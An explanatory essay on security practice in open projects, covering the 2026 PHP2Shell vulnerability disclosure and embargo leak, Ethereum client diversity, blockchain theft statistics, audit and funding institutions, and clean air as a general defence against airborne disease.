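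The security firm Calif started its own audit on July 30, 2026, and reported a working attack on August 11, the same day OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw. When two groups independently find the same flaw within hours of each other, an attacker may well find it too. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on October 17, four days before the fixes.

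#### How the secret got out

PHP's developers had privately given the fix to companies that run or distribute a lot of PHP, so those companies could protect their users as soon as the flaws became public. The plan depended on every recipient keeping quiet. If 50 organizations each had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent.

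On October 20, two days before the planned release, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' official identifiers, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). The user said both had the maximum severity of 10, though PHP rated them 9.2. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) adds that Calif had published a video of its attack by mistake, and that people kept sharing it after Calif took it down. PHP moved its release a day earlier, but before it was ready, a distributor called Chainguard shipped software that contained the fix. Attackers could take that software apart to learn what the flaw was.

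Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified releasing the fix early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports don't hold up. Amazon's record partly supports Lorenc, since it suggests somebody already knew about the flaws. But Chainguard could protect only its own customers, and everyone else had to wait while attackers studied the fix. PHP had no way to stop Chainguard and could only complain afterward.

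#### Who installed the fix

The attacks mostly failed. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a day after the release, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked so far. It also reports that Japanese banks went offline. By the end of October there had been no wave of mass break-ins. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credited the secrecy, which had largely held, and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws.

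Installing the fixes was slower. Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, according to InfoQ. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them (about 15 percent) had versions too old to receive fixes. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the fix. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which came from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix.

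By December people were asking whether the alarm had been excessive, as the title of Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) suggests. The quiet outcome doesn't settle the question, because many sites had installed the fix or gone offline, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had ignored the warnings.

A lack of money was part of the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* reports that the project has one full-time employee. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes the security team as a small group of volunteers and contractors. From July to October they published 15 security notices and handled more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. More staff would have helped in 2024, but they would still have needed a way to choose between the competing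 fixes.

### Several programs for one network

Ethereum's developers expected some of their software to fail, so they designed the network so that a failure in one program need not affect everyone. Several teams write their own versions of the software, called clients, in different programming languages. The people who run the network, called validators, choose which clients to use, and each deposits some ether as a stake. A block of transactions becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the total stake have voted for it, so the effect of a faulty client depends on how much of the stake uses it.

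| Share of stake on the faulty client | If the client crashes | If the client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Under one-third | Blocks still become final | The other clients outvote it |
| One-third to two-thirds | Nothing becomes final for a while | Nothing becomes final for a while |
| Over two-thirds | Nothing becomes final for a while | The invalid block can become final |

In the middle row, the network makes no final decision when its programs disagree, which is the harmless state for a payment system. The same rule would have helped LayerZero's verifier.

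In December 2025, soon after an upgrade, a flaw in a client called Prysm overloaded the machines that ran it. Voting fell to about 75 percent of the stake, just enough to keep finalizing blocks. Finalization would have stopped if Prysm had been twice as popular.

Teams that write their code separately can still make the same mistake. In February 2025, Ethereum's developers tried an upgrade on a test network called Holesky. Three of the main clients had the wrong address for an important contract in their settings. Most validators used one of those three and accepted an invalid block, and the network took about two weeks to recover. Each team had to copy the setting correctly, and none of their ordinary tests had caught the error. It did no lasting harm because the developers had tried the upgrade first on a network whose currency had no value.

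Nobody can tell validators which client to run. At the start of 2024, estimates put the share of one client, Geth, at more than 80 percent, well into the bottom row of the table. A flaw in a smaller client that January frightened people into a public campaign, several large operators switched some of their machines to other clients, and Geth's share fell. Ethereum's rules also give validators a financial reason to avoid failing together. The main penalty for signing contradictory votes, as a share of the validator's deposit, is about three times the fraction of all stake caught doing so around the same time. Each offender therefore loses about 3 percent of its deposit if 1 percent of the stake is caught, and all of it if a third is caught.

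Public proofs also suit a project with no one in charge, because users can run the checker themselves. Outsiders found the gaps in SP1's proofs that way. But the xz backdoor showed that the program people install may differ from the source code they can read. Nethermind ties each proof to a particular compiled program by its hash, so users can check that the two match. This limits the risk of tampering with the code after the proof, though Nethermind says it doesn't eliminate the risk.

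### Live money as a test

Programs on a blockchain often hold millions of dollars that anyone who finds a flaw can take. This is a tougher test than a bug bounty, since the prize is the whole sum and the thief doesn't have to persuade a manager that the flaw is serious. The test also never ends, and people trust a program more after it has held that much money for years.

Balancer, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, lost about $128 million on November 3, 2025. Auditors had reviewed it repeatedly, parts of it had been formally verified, and the design had been in use for years. The thief exploited rounding errors that normally cost people too little to notice, each of which Felten would have called a harmless failure. The thief chained many exchanges together so that these errors added up.

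Four years without a theft is weak evidence that a program is secure. It lets us be 95 percent confident only that the yearly chance of a theft is below about 53 percent, because a program with that yearly risk would still survive four years about 5 percent of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). We could justify a much lower estimate if we knew that many skilled people had tried and failed, but few projects can count the attackers who gave up.

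#### Tracing the 80 percent

Nethermind estimates, without giving a source, that about 80 percent of a year's cryptocurrency losses began outside code on the blockchain, which would make all this testing look misdirected. The closest match is from Halborn, a security firm, whose report on the hundred largest thefts attributes 80.5 percent of the money lost in 2024, but only 56.5 percent of the attacks, to off-chain incidents. In a review of 2024, Halborn also attributed over 80 percent of the value stolen to compromised accounts. Nethermind seems to mean 2025, so either the two years were alike or its figure is from 2024.

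For 2025, a single theft matters a great deal. Nethermind puts that year's total losses at around $3.5 billion, and 80 percent of this is $2.8 billion. Bybit accounts for about $1.5 billion of it. Without Bybit, the off-chain share would be

($2.8 billion − $1.5 billion) / ($3.5 billion − $1.5 billion) = 65 percent.

Most of the money was still lost through off-chain attacks, such as stolen keys and deceived employees. But a single event can change that share a lot, so a project shouldn't use it to divide its security budget. "Off-chain" also describes only where an attack began, and a better contract can still stop some of these attacks. A wallet that permitted fewer operations, for example, would have blocked the method used on Bybit. By Nethermind's own estimate, failures in code cost $500 million to $700 million in 2025, while the industry almost certainly spent less than $100 million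 a year on formal verification.

### Who can insist on a safer design

Open projects have plenty of institutions that find problems. Few of them can make anyone remove an assumption.

The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, started Trillion Dollar Security in May 2025. The project aims for a network where billions of people would each feel safe keeping more than $1,000, and where a company or government would trust a single program with more than $1 trillion. The Foundation first collected weaknesses across the whole system, from wallets and contracts to cloud providers. It then gave priority to wallets, including the problem of people approving transactions they can't read. A wallet that explained each transaction on the user's own device would do more than block one more attack, because it would no longer depend on the website being honest. But the Foundation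 can only publish standards and pay for work, and a wallet maker that ignores the standards can still attract users.

Shared audits let several organizations pay for a review that none of them would buy alone. PHP's 2024 audit, funded in part by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, found the memory problem, but the project failed to fix it because auditors don't decide what gets repaired. Before Ethereum's late-2025 upgrade, the Ethereum Foundation offered up to $2 million to people who found flaws in it. A bounty before release is a stronger safeguard because developers can delay the upgrade until they have fixed the reported flaws, but it still mostly produces a list of specific mistakes.

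Auditors can do deeper work if they ask what the program is supposed to guarantee. When Nethermind's engineers wrote down the intended guarantees for one financial service, they found a rounding error and a safety check that could lock out a legitimate user, before they tried to prove anything.

Statistics on hacked projects are weak evidence of whether audits work. According to Halborn, only 20 percent of the hacked projects on its list had been audited, and they accounted for 10.8 percent of the money lost. But if only 20 percent of all comparable projects had been audited, audited projects were hacked just as often as the rest. Careful teams are also more likely to pay for an audit, so a lower hack rate among audited projects could be due to the team's care rather than the audit.

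Emergency response groups deal with attacks that are already under way. The best known, the Security Alliance, runs a hotline on which volunteers help projects trace stolen money and warn other possible victims. It also wrote an agreement that a project can adopt in advance, allowing friendly hackers to step in during a theft. They may use the same flaw as the thief to move the remaining money to an address the project has chosen, for a limited reward. This can save a great deal of money, and the rescuers don't have to worry about being sued. The project still has to fix the design itself.

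The arrangements that do enforce a safer design don't depend on anyone's continued goodwill. Ethereum applies its two-thirds rule to every validator and automatically penalizes validators that fail together. A compiler that rejects unsafe code gives a volunteer project the same protection it gives Google. Some projects also bind themselves. According to Nethermind, Aave, the lending service that took losses after the Kelp theft, has committed to letting formal verification shape the architecture of all its major new software. Its engineers will then have to state early on what must always be true of that software.

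Law is the other possibility, and it can cover the gaps between projects. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require companies that sell digital products to check the outside components they build in, including free ones. Most of its duties begin in December 2027. A company that sells a server containing xz would then have a legal reason to ask what xz is doing there. The liability Buterin proposes for owners of hacked equipment would also encourage such checks. But either measure could lead companies to collect certificates instead of doing the checks, as happened with some assurance cases.

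All this work needs money, and popular funding schemes tend to overlook it. Buterin notes that donors support the applications they can see and forget the background components those applications rely on. He proposes deep funding, which asks jurors small comparative questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a given project and by how much. AI models compete to predict the remaining answers, and the scheme allocates money according to the models that agree best with the jurors. This might have directed money to xz or PHP's memory code. But jurors would have to know that a component mattered, and before March 2024 few people would have guessed that xz had anything to do with logging in.

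### Vaccines and clean air

Biological defense has a similar division. Vaccines and diagnostic tests work against a known germ or family of germs, so somebody has to identify the danger first. Clean air works against any airborne disease, including new ones. Buterin likes it for this reason, and because filters can help before any authority recognizes an outbreak.

The reasoning is simple for a room where the air mixes well. If an infected person breathes out q germs an hour into a room of volume V, and clean air replaces the room's air a times an hour, the concentration settles at about

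q / (aV).

Raising a from 2 to 8 cuts the concentration of any airborne germ to a quarter, provided the filters are on and people aren't breathing in each other's faces. Filters do little about a disease that spreads through water, insects or touch.

In Buterin's story of a pandemic in 2042, most people take no action at first and rely on filtered air. Later, 60 percent of them wear masks when a detector finds the virus, and stay home if they test positive. Suppose each case would infect three other people without any precautions, and clean air halves this to 1.5. If the 60 percent each reduce how much they spread the disease by a fraction e, the outbreak shrinks when

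1.5 × (1 − 0.6e) < 1,

which means that e must be more than about 56 percent. With no filtering, even perfect behavior by the 60 percent would leave the figure at 1.2, and the outbreak would grow. The general measure makes the specific ones easier, even though it doesn't stop the disease alone.

A specific measure such as a vaccine protects a person on a crowded bus as well as in a well-run office, and large trials can measure that protection directly, but vaccines take time to develop. Researchers published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and the first mass vaccinations began that December, which was very fast by past standards. Clean air could help protect people during some of those months, much as a general software protection holds off attackers while programmers write a fix.

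Neither kind of measure can have a proof like the ones for software. A computer follows a program's rules almost exactly, but nobody has a complete set of rules for an immune system or for how people move and talk in a crowded school. Researchers have to run experiments instead, and their results hold for the people, buildings and germs they studied. A vaccine trial also tests against the strains circulating at the time, and later strains may be different.

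Engineers can reliably measure what share of particles a filter removes. It is harder to find out whether this prevents illness, because people also catch diseases in places without the filter. Trials of air cleaning in care homes have had mixed results, so the evidence is weaker than it is for the best vaccines. The case for clean air rests more on physics and on how few guesses it needs than on these trials.

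Clean indoor air, like safer software design, needs someone who can require it. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for how much clean air a room needs to limit infection. A building's owner has to meet it only if a local authority writes it into the rules.
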